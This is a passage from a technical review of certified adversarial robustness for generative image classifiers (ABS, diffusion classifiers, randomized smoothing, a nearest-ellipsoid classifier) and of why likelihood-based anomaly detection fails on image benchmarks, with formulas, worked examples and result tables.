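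The paper's closed formula does not follow from these inequalities. It adds the distance $d$ to a log-likelihood where a term in $d^2$ belongs, and it gives $K_0$ the wrong sign. This may be only a misprint, but if the code contained the same error, the published radii would be wrong.

On MNIST, the mean $L_2$ radius was 0.690 for ABS and 0.601 for Binary ABS. An earlier certified network by Hein and Andriushchenko had a mean of 0.48 at a similar accuracy of 99%. For $L_\infty$, a pixel-by-pixel version of the argument gave a median of 0.06. The attacks on ABS needed a median change of 2.3 under $L_2$ and 0.23 under $L_\infty$, well above the radii the proof covers.

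Some of the gap arises because the proof assumes the attacker can move directly away from the correct reconstruction and directly towards the wrong one at the same time, which is possible only if the input lies on the line between them. If the two reconstructions in the example stayed fixed and their directions from the input were at right angles, the attacker would need a shift of 1.39 rather than 1.

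The proof also assumes that the search for codes finds the global optimum. A poor search is harmless for the correct class, because any code gives a valid lower bound on the score. But if the search misses the closest image for another class, it overstates $d$. If the true $d$ in the example were 5 instead of 6, the radius would be 0.5, not 1.

Schott and colleagues consider the search reliable because the codes have few dimensions and the method tries many random starting points. Across ten runs with different random seeds, the mean radius varied by only about 0.005. This supports their view, but all ten runs could have missed the same narrow region. The proof also assumes that the classifier finds the best codes for the attacked image.

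Half of the argument, the lower bound, applies to a VAE trained without labels. It limits how far a perturbation can reduce an image's score. With $r=4$, $\sigma=1$ and a shift of 1, the score can drop by at most $(5^2-4^2)/2=4.5$ nats. A small perturbation therefore cannot make a normal image look very unlikely, but stopping an attacker from making an anomaly look normal would require an upper bound. Other guarantees for VAEs limit how far the reconstruction can move. Neither kind of guarantee keeps the predicted label from changing, because the likelihood under a wrong class may still exceed the likelihood under the right one.

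### How fast a diffusion classifier's output can change

*Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) derives a robustness certificate for the plain diffusion classifier, which chooses the class whose label best helps a network remove noise. The proof does not cover the step in which RDC adjusts the image before classifying it, so it does not guarantee RDC's 75.67% robust accuracy.

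The proof relies on the fact that the classifier averages its errors over random noise. A small shift of the image also shifts the cloud of noisy copies, but the old and new clouds overlap almost entirely. If the pixel values and the network's outputs all lie between 0 and 1, the average error can change only gradually, however erratic the network is. The class probabilities are then Lipschitz, meaning that their slope has an upper limit. Dividing the gap between the two most probable classes by twice this limit gives the certified radius,

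$$R=\frac{\sqrt2\,(p_A-p_B)}{\big(\sqrt{2/\pi}+2/\sqrt D\big)\,\frac1T\sum_t w_t/\sigma_t},$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two highest class probabilities, $D$ is the number of pixel values, and $w_t$ is the weight on noise level $\sigma_t$, of which there are $T$. The radius hardly depends on $D$, so the guarantee does not weaken as images get larger.

The guarantee is very weak, however. Even if the classifier were completely certain, with $p_A=1$ and $p_B=0$, the formula would give a radius of only 0.39. With the original weights, the mean radius was 0.0002, about a twentieth of the smallest change to one pixel value in an ordinary image file.

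Low noise levels cause much of the problem because each one adds $w_t/\sigma_t$ to the denominator. Equal weights raised the mean radius to 0.009, and ignoring levels with $\sigma_t$ of 0.5 or less raised it to 0.156. But lightly noised copies are also the easiest to recognise. Chen and colleagues warn that true robustness may fall when the weights shift towards high noise, even though the certified radius grows.

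The bound is loose because it assumes that the probabilities change at the maximum rate all the way from the original image to the attacked one. A maximum radius of 0.39 corresponds to a slope of about 1.3 per unit of $L_2$ distance, but the steepest slope that Chen and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 was below 0.02. They could not use the measured value in the proof because a search can miss the steepest slope, just as an attack can miss an adversarial example.

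### Randomized smoothing

A method called randomized smoothing gives larger radii. It adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common label. If $p_A$ is the share of copies that receive the winning label and $p_B$ the share that receive the runner-up, the certified $L_2$ radius is

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

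Suppose that the noise has standard deviation $\sigma=0.25$, and that the classifier labels 99% of the noisy copies of a photograph "cat" and the other 1% "dog". In the worst case for the defender, all the "dog" points lie beyond a flat boundary. Since 1% of the copies fall beyond it, the boundary must be 2.33 standard deviations from the photograph. An attacker who moves the photograph straight towards the boundary has to shift it by $2.33\times0.25=0.58$ before the classifier labels half the copies "dog". Any other arrangement of the "dog" points requires at least as large a shift.

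The example also shows why this method improves on a single slope limit. The share of votes changes fastest when the vote is evenly split and slowly when it is nearly unanimous, so assuming the fastest rate throughout would certify a radius of only 0.31 from the same votes.

The vote shares can't be computed exactly, so they are estimated from a sample. Unlike the search in ABS, this estimate has a known margin of error. Chen and colleagues replace $p_A$ with a lower confidence limit, which has at most a 0.1% chance of exceeding the true $p_A$ for any one image, and set $p_B=1-p_A$. They classify 10,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 image. Even if all the copies get the same label, the confidence limit is 99.93%, which gives a radius of 0.80 at $\sigma=0.25$. Larger radii require more copies or stronger noise, and stronger noise makes the images harder to classify.

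### Labelling noisy images with a diffusion model

Smoothing works only if the underlying classifier can recognise noisy images. Earlier methods either trained an ordinary network on noisy images or used a diffusion model to remove the noise before an ordinary network classified them. The plain diffusion classifier is designed for clean images, so Chen and colleagues extended it to noisy ones.

The exact version uses an ELBO derived for an image that already has noise of level $\tau$. It adds more noise to the image and measures how well the model, given each label, predicts a slightly less noisy version. This method certifies 77.4% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.25 but only 35.7% at 0.75.

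The version that works better uses an approximation. It denoises the input $x_\tau$ once without a label, adds more noise to the original noisy input and denoises the result under each candidate label. The class score is

$$s_y=-\sum_{t>\tau}w_t\,\big\|h(x_\tau,\sigma_\tau)-h(x_t,\sigma_t,y)\big\|_2^2,$$

where $h$ is the network's estimate of the clean image. The winning label is the one under which the new estimates stay closest to the original one. Chen and colleagues show that this is roughly equivalent to averaging the exact score over several noisy versions of the denoised image, at almost no extra cost.

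With 1,000 noise levels, this classifier had a clean accuracy of 91.2% on 512 CIFAR-10 images. Its certified accuracy was 82.2% at radius 0.25, 70.7% at 0.5 and 54.5% at 0.75. At radius 1.0, it needed stronger noise, which reduced clean accuracy to 77.3% and certified accuracy to 38.2%.

These results establish that a classifier built from a diffusion model can be robust on photographs, which the attacks on RDC could not show. At an $L_2$ budget of 0.5, this classifier has at least 70.7% accuracy on the test sample under any attack, apart from the small statistical risk, whereas the score-based classifier had 0% accuracy under attack.

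The guarantee is much weaker for $L_\infty$ perturbations. An $L_2$ radius of 0.75 covers changes of up to about 3.4/255 in every value of a CIFAR-10 image, but covering the usual $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255 would require a radius of 1.74.

The scores also depart from Bayes' rule in practice. Chen and colleagues found that the plain diffusion classifier was 44.53% accurate with the loss weights that give a true ELBO, and 94.92% accurate with the loss weights used to train the network. The more accurate classifier therefore does not compare likelihood bounds in the strict sense.

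They also tested the approximate version on ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, using only 1,000 noisy copies of each image. The table compares it with two other smoothed classifiers. Consistency training teaches an ordinary network to give the same answer on different noisy copies, and DensePure denoises each copy with a diffusion model before an ordinary network classifies it.

| Classifier | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 |
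|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency training | 36.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% | 16.6% |
| DensePure | 35.4% | 29.3% | 26.0% | 18.6% |
| Noised diffusion classifier | 46.3% | 38.3% | 35.2% | 32.8% |

The diffusion classifier's clean accuracy was 54.4% for the two smaller radii and 43.5% for the others. Chen and colleagues retrained the competing networks because no code existed for images of this size, so the comparison depends partly on how well they retrained them.

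Certifying one of these images took about 28 hours on a single GPU. It would have taken about 35 days without a shortcut that discards unlikely classes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits are mainly theoretical for now.

### What smoothing contributes

The proof behind these figures comes entirely from smoothing, which works with any classifier. The diffusion model only affects how often the noisy copies receive the right label. Comparing its certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 with those of smoothed discriminative networks, as below, gives an idea of how much that matters.

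| Classifier inside the smoothing | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network trained on noisy images | 61.0% | 43.0% | 32.0% |
| Diffusion denoiser, then an ordinary network | 76.6% | 59.8% | 41.0% |
| DensePure | 76.6% | 64.6% | 50.4% |
| Noised diffusion classifier | 82.2% | 70.7% | 54.5% |

An ordinary network with no generative model already has 61.0% certified accuracy at the smallest radius. The second row is the closest comparison because Chen and colleagues took its diffusion model from the same source but used it only as a denoiser. Using the diffusion model to classify as well raised certified accuracy by 5.6 points at radius 0.25 and 13.5 points at 0.75.

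But some forms of the generative decision rule do not help. When Chen and colleagues denoised each noisy copy and then applied the plain diffusion classifier, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25 was 68.8%, lower than for both methods that denoise the image and then use an ordinary network. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from scoring the noisy image directly rather than treating a denoised guess as a clean image.

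The lead also disappears at larger radii. At a radius of 1.0, two discriminative training methods reached 38.0% and 37.8%, nearly the same as the diffusion classifier's 38.2%. The diffusion classifier used a tenth as many noisy copies, which puts it at a disadvantage, especially at large radii.

### The nearest-ellipsoid classifier

*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, May 2026) proposed a certificate that uses the shape of the class densities instead of thousands of noisy copies of each input.

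The starting point is a result by Pal and colleagues about when a robust classifier can exist. If the classes are equally common, each class must put most of its probability in a region of small volume, a property they call localisation. This is necessary but not sufficient, since the regions could overlap. A robust classifier does exist if, in addition, few inputs of any class fall near another class's region. In symbols, each class $i$ needs a region $S_i$ such that

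$$p_i(S_i)\ge1-\delta,\qquad p_i\Big(\bigcup_{j\neq i}S_j^{+2\epsilon}\Big)\le\gamma,$$

where $S_j^{+2\epsilon}$ contains every point within $2\epsilon$ of $S_j$. Some classifier then has an error of at most $\delta+\gamma$ under any $L_2$ shift of up to $\epsilon$.

For general data, nobody knows how to find these regions. Emmanouilidis and colleagues point out that for Gaussian classes the regions can be ellipsoids around the means, and their probabilities follow from standard distributions. For example, if two circular Gaussians in two dimensions have standard deviation 1 and means 8 apart, a circle of radius 2.45 around each mean contains 95% of that class. For $\epsilon=0.5$, the enlarged circle has radius 3.45, so its edge is 4.55 from the other mean, and fewer than three in a million inputs from the other class fall inside. A classifier with a robust error of barely more than 5% must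 therefore exist.

The classifier they build estimates a mean $\mu_i$, a covariance $\Sigma_i$ and a frequency $\pi_i$ for each class, and chooses the class with the highest score:

$$s_i(x)=-(x-\mu_i)^\top\Sigma_i^{-1}(x-\mu_i)-\log\det\Sigma_i+2\log\pi_i.$$

The first term is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which explains the name "nearest ellipsoid". The method is otherwise classical quadratic discriminant analysis, which applies Bayes' rule with one Gaussian per class.

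Because the scores are quadratic, there is a simple formula for the certified radius. Let $m$ be the gap between the two highest scores. Let $c$ be the largest value of $\|\Sigma_{*}^{-1}(x-\mu_{*})-\Sigma_i^{-1}(x-\mu_i)\|_2$ over the losing classes, where the asterisk marks the winner. Let $\lambda$ be the smallest eigenvalue of any matrix $\Sigma_i^{-1}-\Sigma_*^{-1}$. The prediction cannot change within

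$$R=\frac{m}{c+\sqrt{c^2+\max(-\lambda,0)\,m}}.$$

For two classes with means −2 and 2 and standard deviation 1, an input at 2 has $m=16$, $c=4$ and $\lambda=0$. The formula gives a radius of 2, which is exactly the distance to the boundary at zero.

The formula also accounts for the weakness caused by unequal covariances. In the earlier two-feature example with standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.2, a shift of about 0.10 was enough to fool the classifier. At the narrow class's mean, $m$ is about 106, $c$ is 50 and $\lambda$ is −9,975, so the certified radius is 0.098.

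This radius follows from algebra on the fitted scores, so it holds even if the data are not Gaussian. A poor fit may lower accuracy or shrink the gaps between scores, but it doesn't invalidate the certificate. In tests on synthetic Gaussian classes, certified accuracy was close to accuracy under PGD, so a stronger attack or a tighter proof could change these figures only slightly.

### From features to pixels

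Photographs do not form one Gaussian per class in pixel space, so Emmanouilidis and colleagues apply the method to features. They start with FARE-4, a version of the CLIP image encoder that other researchers fine-tuned to resist adversarial perturbations. They freeze it and train a few added layers to separate the classes and make each one spread equally in all directions. This reduces the mismatch between covariances, which would otherwise shrink the radius. Any robustness therefore comes partly from the encoder's adversarial training.

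The formula now certifies a radius in feature space, but an attacker changes pixels. The certified pixel radius is the feature radius divided by the encoder's local Lipschitz constant, which is the largest factor by which the encoder can stretch a small change near the image. If the feature radius is 2 and the constant is 4, the pixel radius is 0.5.

Emmanouilidis and colleagues estimate this constant with CLEVER, which samples slopes near the image and extrapolates to the steepest one. If the true constant in the example were 8 rather than 4, the pixel radius would be 0.25. The feature-space radius is therefore proven, while the pixel-space radius is only an estimate. Chen and colleagues kept measured slopes out of their proof for the same reason.

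Another theorem covers features that are only approximately Gaussian. If the KL divergence between the true feature distribution and the fitted mixture is at most $\kappa$, the certified accuracy on real features is lower than on the mixture by at most $\sqrt{\kappa/2}$. A divergence of 0.02 nats could lower certified accuracy by ten percentage points, and at 2 nats the theorem guarantees nothing. The features of every class passed a test for normality, but such a test does not measure the KL divergence. The proof also counts every input with a stable prediction, correct or not.

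This theorem is consistent with Fetaya and colleagues' example of a nearly perfect density model that is easy to fool. The fitted model in that example would have a low certified accuracy, and the theorem only limits how much lower the accuracy on real data can be.

The table shows the results on CIFAR-10. SmoothAdv is a discriminative network that combines smoothing with adversarial training. The results in the first row depend on the estimated Lipschitz constant, whereas those in the other two rows come from smoothing and have a statistical guarantee.

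| Classifier | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest ellipsoid | 84.5% | 78.2% | 40.5% |
| Noised diffusion classifier | 82.2% | 70.7% | 38.2% |
| SmoothAdv | 81.0% | 54.4% | 34.8% |

The nearest-ellipsoid classifier has the highest figures and a clean accuracy of 90.14%, but a modest error in the Lipschitz constant could erase its lead. The SmoothAdv figures come from Emmanouilidis and colleagues. Chen and colleagues list a lower figure for that method at radius 0.25, 68.0%, perhaps because they cite a version with different training data. The diffusion classifier beats the higher SmoothAdv figure at this radius by about one point.

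On ImageNet, the nearest-ellipsoid classifier reached 45.7% at radius 1.0 and 31.1% at 2.0, compared with 67.0% and 42.2% for DensePure. It took 2.7 minutes per image, compared with 36.5 for DensePure and 3.0 for ordinary randomized smoothing.

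## Detection benchmarks: likelihood as a test for anomalous inputs

A certified radius guarantees that a classifier's label stays the same near an input, even if the label makes no sense. For example, a classifier of animals and vehicles may label a photograph of a house number "ship" throughout the radius. Researchers expected to detect such inputs by their low density $p(x)$, but tests on ordinary image datasets in 2018 showed that deep density models often assign higher likelihood to anomalies than to normal data.

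### Low density as a sign of novelty

Rejecting improbable inputs is an older idea than deep learning. *Detecting Novel Classes with Applications to Fault Diagnosis* (1992) combined kernel density estimates and mixture models into a classifier that could reject classes missing from its training data, and tested it on a NASA fault diagnosis task. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, Bishop (1994) argued that novel inputs are an important source of error once a neural network is in routine use. He proposed a way to measure novelty and tested it on a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines.

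*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) describes Bishop's rule, which accepts an input if $p(x)>\lambda$ and rejects it otherwise. The threshold $\lambda$ might be set so that 95% of normal inputs pass.

*Neural Networks* (Bishop, 1995) explains a different rule, which rejects an input if the network's highest class probability falls below a threshold. This catches inputs where the classes overlap. In the earlier example with two Gaussian classes at −2 and 2, it would reject $x=0$ and accept $x=10$, whereas the density rule does the opposite.

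### House numbers under a model of animals and vehicles

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained the normalizing flow Glow on several image datasets and measured the likelihood it assigned to images from other datasets. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood of an image in bits per dimension, so a lower number means a higher likelihood. FashionMNIST contains small grayscale pictures of clothing.

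| Glow trained on | Tested on | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test images | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN house numbers | 2.389 |
| SVHN | SVHN house numbers | 2.057 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST test images | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST digits | 1.833 |
| MNIST | MNIST digits | 1.262 |

The CIFAR-10 model encodes a house number from the SVHN dataset in about 3,300 fewer bits, on average, than a CIFAR-10 photograph, which means it assigns the house number a higher likelihood. Histograms showed that the whole distribution of likelihoods had shifted, so a few outliers do not explain the difference in averages. A Glow model trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, also assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers than to faces. Another, trained on ImageNet, assigned much higher likelihoods to SVHN than to ImageNet, and slightly higher ones to the two CIFAR datasets.

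The problem extends beyond flows, as a PixelCNN and a VAE gave the same inverted ranking on both pairs in the table. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows had almost no effect. Stopping training early would not have helped either, because the house-number images had higher likelihoods throughout training.

Reversing the detector to reject inputs that are too likely would not repair it, because the effect works in only one direction. A Glow trained on SVHN does not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images than to SVHN images, so a reversed detector would fail on them. In practice, nobody knows beforehand what kind of anomaly will arrive.

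### Simple images are cheap to encode

Nalisnick and colleagues traced part of the effect to contrast. They approximated the log-likelihood by a quadratic function around the average image. If two datasets have the same mean, the expected difference in log-likelihood between anomalies $q$ and training data $p^*$ is then

$$\mathbb E_q[\log p(x)]-\mathbb E_{p^*}[\log p(x)]\approx\tfrac12\operatorname{Tr}\big\{\nabla^2\log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q-\Sigma_{p^*})\big\},$$

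where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of each dataset and $x_0$ the shared mean. Where the log density curves downwards, data with less variance score higher. A one-dimensional model $\mathcal N(0,1)$ shows why. Data with standard deviation 1 lose an average of 0.5 nats relative to the peak, and data with standard deviation 0.5 lose only 0.125.

SVHN and CIFAR-10 have similar means, but SVHN has the smaller variance in all three colour channels. For a version of Glow that changes volumes by the same factor everywhere, the formula predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN than for CIFAR-10 regardless of the model's parameters, and the trained model showed this result. Reducing the contrast of images by moving every pixel towards middle gray also raised their likelihood under Glow. The quadratic approximation is crude, and Nalisnick and colleagues derived the prediction only for the constant-volume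 version.

Contrast is one aspect of an image's complexity. Images of a single colour take only 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model, far fewer than images from any real dataset. Serrà and colleagues proposed in 2020 that a likelihood mostly measures how hard an image is to compress. Images of house numbers have large smooth areas where each pixel resembles its neighbours, so they take few bits to encode under almost any image model.

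Work by Kirichenko and colleagues (2020) helps to explain why a model trained on animals encodes house numbers so well. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) credits Kirichenko's work with showing that the architecture of flows makes them focus on fine local detail and correlations between pixels. Images of house numbers and animals share much of this local structure, despite their different subjects.

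Nalisnick and colleagues' figures support this. House numbers take 2.389 bits per dimension to encode under the CIFAR-10 model and 2.057 under a model trained on house numbers, a difference of about 1,000 bits per image. The CIFAR-10 model therefore encodes house numbers less efficiently than a specialised model does, but they are so simple that they still need fewer bits than photographs. If local image structure is the cause, the paradox should be less common in other kinds of data, and *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) reports in its title that it is rare in tabular data.

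### High density with almost no probability

The trained models never generate images of house numbers, even though they assign them such high likelihood. This is possible because density is probability per unit of volume, so a region of high density can have too little volume to contain much probability.

A standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, shows that samples can fall far from the point of highest density. Its log density at distance $r$ from the origin is a constant minus $r^2/2$, so the density is highest at the origin. But the squared distance of a random sample from the origin averages 3,072, and nearly all samples lie at distances between 53 and 58, close to $\sqrt{3072}\approx55$. This thin shell is called the typical set. It excludes the origin, where the log density is about 1,536 nats higher than at a typical sample.

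A rough count suggests that house numbers are in a similar position. Treat the costs above as code lengths. The CIFAR-10 model then gives a typical house-number image a probability of about $2^{-7339}$, compared with $2^{-10641}$ for a photograph. Since the model trained on SVHN encodes a house number in about 6,319 bits, there are at most about $2^{6319}$ typical house-number images. Together they have a probability of at most about

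$$2^{6319}\times2^{-7339}=2^{-1020}$$

under the CIFAR-10 model. Each single image is more likely than a photograph, but there are far too few of them for one ever to appear in a sample.

The Gaussian shell is only a rough picture of what happens inside a flow. In the ordinary Glow, house numbers had a higher likelihood than photographs because of the determinant in the change-of-variables formula. Their density in the flow's Gaussian output space was slightly lower than that of photographs, so they were not close to its centre.

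Typical sets also do not explain why the model assigns house numbers a high density. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath argued in 2021 that this is an estimation error. If house numbers almost never occur among photographs of animals and vehicles, their true density should be close to zero. Training would not remove such an error because, by the count above, moving all of the misplaced probability to real photographs would improve the average likelihood by only around $2^{-1020}$ bits. Fetaya and colleagues' counterexample relied on the same weakness of average likelihood, but its inputs came from an attacker rather than a second dataset.

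Kamkari and colleagues explain geometrically where such errors can occur. They use local intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which one can move from an input and stay on the surface around which the model concentrates its density. Their example is a three-dimensional model with two Gaussian components. The normal component has weight $1-\delta$ and forms a flat disc, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in two directions and a tiny $\varepsilon$ in the third. The anomalous component has weight $\delta$ and forms a thin needle, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in one direction and $\varepsilon$ in the other two. The needle's centre is denser than the disc's whenever $\varepsilon<\sigma\delta$. With $\sigma=1$, $\delta=10^{-6}$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-8}$, the needle's centre is 100 times as dense as the disc's, although only one sample in a million comes from the needle.

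This accounts for the one-way pattern. A model can assign high density to data with fewer dimensions than the training data while giving them almost no total probability. If it assigned high density to more complex data, they would occupy so much volume that the model would start to generate them. The explanation still needs Kirichenko and colleagues' finding, or something like it, because geometry shows only that the error takes up little probability, not why it occurs on house numbers.

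Kamkari and colleagues use this explanation to build a detector that accepts an input only if both its likelihood and its local dimension are high. For a diffusion model, they make several slightly noisy copies of the input and record the direction in which the model would move each copy to remove the noise. These directions point back towards the surface, so the local dimension is approximately $d-\operatorname{rank}S(x)$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values and the columns of $S(x)$ are the recorded directions. They report that the detector matches or outperforms the best methods that use the same underlying models.

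### The same data in other coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh raise an objection that applies even to a perfect density estimate. A density depends on the coordinates used for the data, and an invertible change of coordinates can alter how any two points rank by density without adding or removing information.

Suppose $x$ lies between 0 and 1 with density $2x$. One could record the same measurement as $z=x^2$ or $z=x^4$. In one dimension, the change-of-variables formula divides the density of $x$ by the slope $|dz/dx|$ to give the density of $z$.

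| Coordinate | Density formula | At $x=0.1$ | At $x=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | $2x$ | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| $x^2$ | $2x/2x=1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x^4$ | $2x/4x^3=1/(2x^2)$ | 50 | 0.62 |

The point 0.1 looks anomalous in the first coordinate, neither point does in the second, and 0.9 does in the third. Le Lan and Dinh show that, under weak assumptions, a change of coordinates can make any distribution uniform, in any number of dimensions. Every input then has the same density, so neither a density threshold nor a test for typical density can tell inputs apart.

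Probability alone does not determine which inputs are anomalies. For a standard Gaussian, a detector can reject the 5% of samples beyond ±1.96 or the 5% within ±0.063 of the centre, and both rules accept 95% of the data. Preferring the first rule means assuming that equal distances on this particular scale matter equally. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that anyone who uses densities to find anomalies relies on such an assumption and should state it.

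The objection applies to a generative classifier's decisions to reject an input, but not to its labels. A change of coordinates divides $p(x\mid y)$ by the same factor for every class, so the factor cancels in Bayes' rule and the labels stay the same.

The argument only partly explains the benchmark failures. It shows that even a good density may fail to detect anomalies, but it does not predict that house numbers would score higher than photographs in pixel values, the coordinates everyone used.

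### Correcting the likelihood

The same cancellation makes ratios of densities attractive as anomaly scores. Ren and colleagues proposed one in 2019:

$$\mathrm{LLR}(x)=\log p_\theta(x)-\log p_{\theta_0}(x).$$

The second model, $\theta_0$, learns from randomly corrupted training images. The corruption should destroy the objects but preserve general statistics such as smoothness, so that subtracting this model's log-likelihood from the first model's leaves the evidence about the objects. A low log-likelihood ratio indicates an anomaly. The method's weakness is that the second model depends on the amount of corruption. If there is too little, the model learns the objects too, and if there is too much, it no longer captures what ordinary images have in common. The method may also miss an anomaly that differs from the training data only in its background.

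Serrà and colleagues replaced the background model with a standard image compressor. If $L(x)$ is the length of the compressed file in bits, their score is

$$S(x)=-\log_2p(x)-L(x),$$

and a high score indicates an anomaly. Suppose the compressor needs 13,000 bits for a photograph and 8,500 for a house number, both invented figures. With the costs from Glow, the photograph scores about $10{,}640-13{,}000=-2{,}360$ and the house number about $7{,}340-8{,}500=-1{,}160$, so the house number now looks more anomalous. The correction works only as far as the compressor measures the kind of simplicity that misled the model, and different compressors give different lengths.

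A typicality test, which Nalisnick and colleagues proposed in 2019, rejects inputs that are either too unlikely or too likely. For a group of $N$ inputs it computes

$$\Big|-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\log p(x_n)-H\Big|,$$

where $H$ is the average negative log-likelihood of normal data, and rejects the group if the result is too large. The test is stronger for large groups because random variation averages out. If anomalies differ from normal inputs by one standard deviation, a single anomaly is hard to spot, but the average of 25 is off by five standard errors. For a group, however, the test does not show which inputs are anomalous, and it accepts any anomaly whose likelihood happens to be ordinary.

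Choi and colleagues trained several models and scored each input by WAIC, the mean of the models' log-likelihoods minus their variance. The score assumes that the log-likelihoods vary more across models for anomalies than for normal inputs, which is doubtful when every model gives images of house numbers a high likelihood for the same reason.

*DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) compares many unsupervised detectors on 12 pairs formed from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes), SVHN and CelebA. The table shows the AUROC on four of the pairs, with the normal dataset named first, and the average over all 12. Density of states, in the third row, learns which values a model's statistics take on normal data. The last two methods use a diffusion model.

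| Score | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 / CelebA | SVHN / CIFAR-10 | All 12 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typicality test | 0.714 | 0.558 | 0.469 | 0.957 | 0.701 |
| WAIC | 0.760 | 0.476 | 0.469 | 0.978 | 0.698 |
| Density of states | 0.752 | 0.504 | 0.456 | 0.911 | 0.693 |
| Likelihood | 0.545 | 0.558 | 0.599 | 0.635 | 0.584 |
| Complexity correction | 0.540 | 0.552 | 0.583 | 0.625 | 0.576 |

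None of these scores reliably solves the original problem, and the averages overstate how well the first three work. The typicality test averages 0.97 on the three pairs in which SVHN is the normal dataset and 0.61 on the other nine. Glow's plain likelihood already ranks the images correctly on those three pairs. On CIFAR-10 against CelebA, the typicality test does slightly worse than guessing.

The complexity correction made the likelihood slightly worse at detecting anomalies, but this is weak evidence against the correction. The uncorrected likelihood had an AUROC of 0.545 on house numbers, so it did not rank them as more normal than photographs and there was little to fix. Kamkari and colleagues did find inverted likelihoods in diffusion models on colour images, so inversion probably depends on the model and how one computes its likelihood. Javid and colleagues did not test Ren's likelihood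 ratio.

*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticises all these repairs for using only one or a few numbers derived from the model's final likelihood, when the model's internal parts contain more information.

### Scores from diffusion models

Diffusion models offer an alternative to likelihood. One adds noise to an image, lets the model remove it, and measures how far the result is from the original:

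$$s(x)=\mathbb E_{t,\epsilon}\big[\|D_\theta(x_t,t)-x\|_2^2\big],$$

where $x_t$ is the noisy image and $D_\theta$ the model's estimate of the clean one. A model trained only on faces should restore faces better than house numbers. DDPM-OOD, a detector of this kind from 2023, has an average AUROC of 0.817 in Javid and colleagues' comparison and reaches 0.944 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

This score can also invert, for much the same reason as the likelihood. Javid and colleagues prove that, for the best possible denoiser of the normal data, the average error on anomalies minus the average error on normal data is

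$$\Delta=(V_q-V_p)+M.$$

Here $V_p$ is the error that remains when an ideal denoiser for normal data restores normal data, $V_q$ is the error that remains when an ideal denoiser for anomalies restores anomalies, and $M\ge0$ measures the mismatch between the two distributions. If anomalies are much easier to denoise than normal data, $V_q-V_p$ is negative and can exceed $M$ in magnitude.

A one-dimensional example shows how the noise level can reverse a denoising detector's ranking. Let normal inputs be −1 or 1, equally often, and let the anomaly be 0. Noise with standard deviation 3 mostly hides which normal value was the input, so the denoiser outputs a value close to 0. Its mean squared error is about 0.90 on normal inputs and 0.09 on the anomaly, so a detector that treats higher error as more anomalous ranks them the wrong way round. With standard deviation 0.5, the errors are about 0.07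 and 0.63, and the ranking is right. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also stresses that the choice of noise level matters for scores based on diffusion loss.

Even where reconstruction error fails to identify an anomaly, the denoiser's sensitivity to its input may succeed. An input at 0 is halfway between the two normal values, so a small change in it moves the denoiser's estimate a long way towards one of them. At a noise level of 0.5, the slope of the denoiser is 4 at 0 and about 0.005 at the normal value 1. Javid and colleagues prove a version of this for normal data on two parallel sheets with anomalies halfway between them. Under heavy noise, the anomalies have lower reconstruction error than the normal data, but the denoiser's remaining uncertainty is higher for the anomalies at every noise level.

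Their detector, DUO, adds the two signals:

$$S(x)=\gamma z_R(x)+(1-\gamma)z_J(x),$$

where $z_R$ is the reconstruction error and $z_J$ the sensitivity, both rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1 on normal data. To measure sensitivity, DUO nudges the noisy image in 32 random directions and records how strongly an intermediate layer of the network responds. It needs no anomalies for tuning. To choose the layer, it takes the one whose sensitivity best separates normal images from rotated and flipped copies of them, which assumes that real anomalies affect the network in a similar way.

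| Score | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 / CelebA | SVHN / CIFAR-10 | All 12 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (DDPM-OOD) | 0.944 | 0.618 | 0.642 | 0.963 | 0.817 |
| Denoising path (DiffPath) | 0.729 | 0.554 | 0.885 | 0.919 | 0.784 |
| Denoising uncertainty (EigenScore) | 0.810 | 0.880 | 0.873 | 0.992 | 0.838 |
| DUO | 0.986 | 0.876 | 0.872 | 0.995 | 0.897 |

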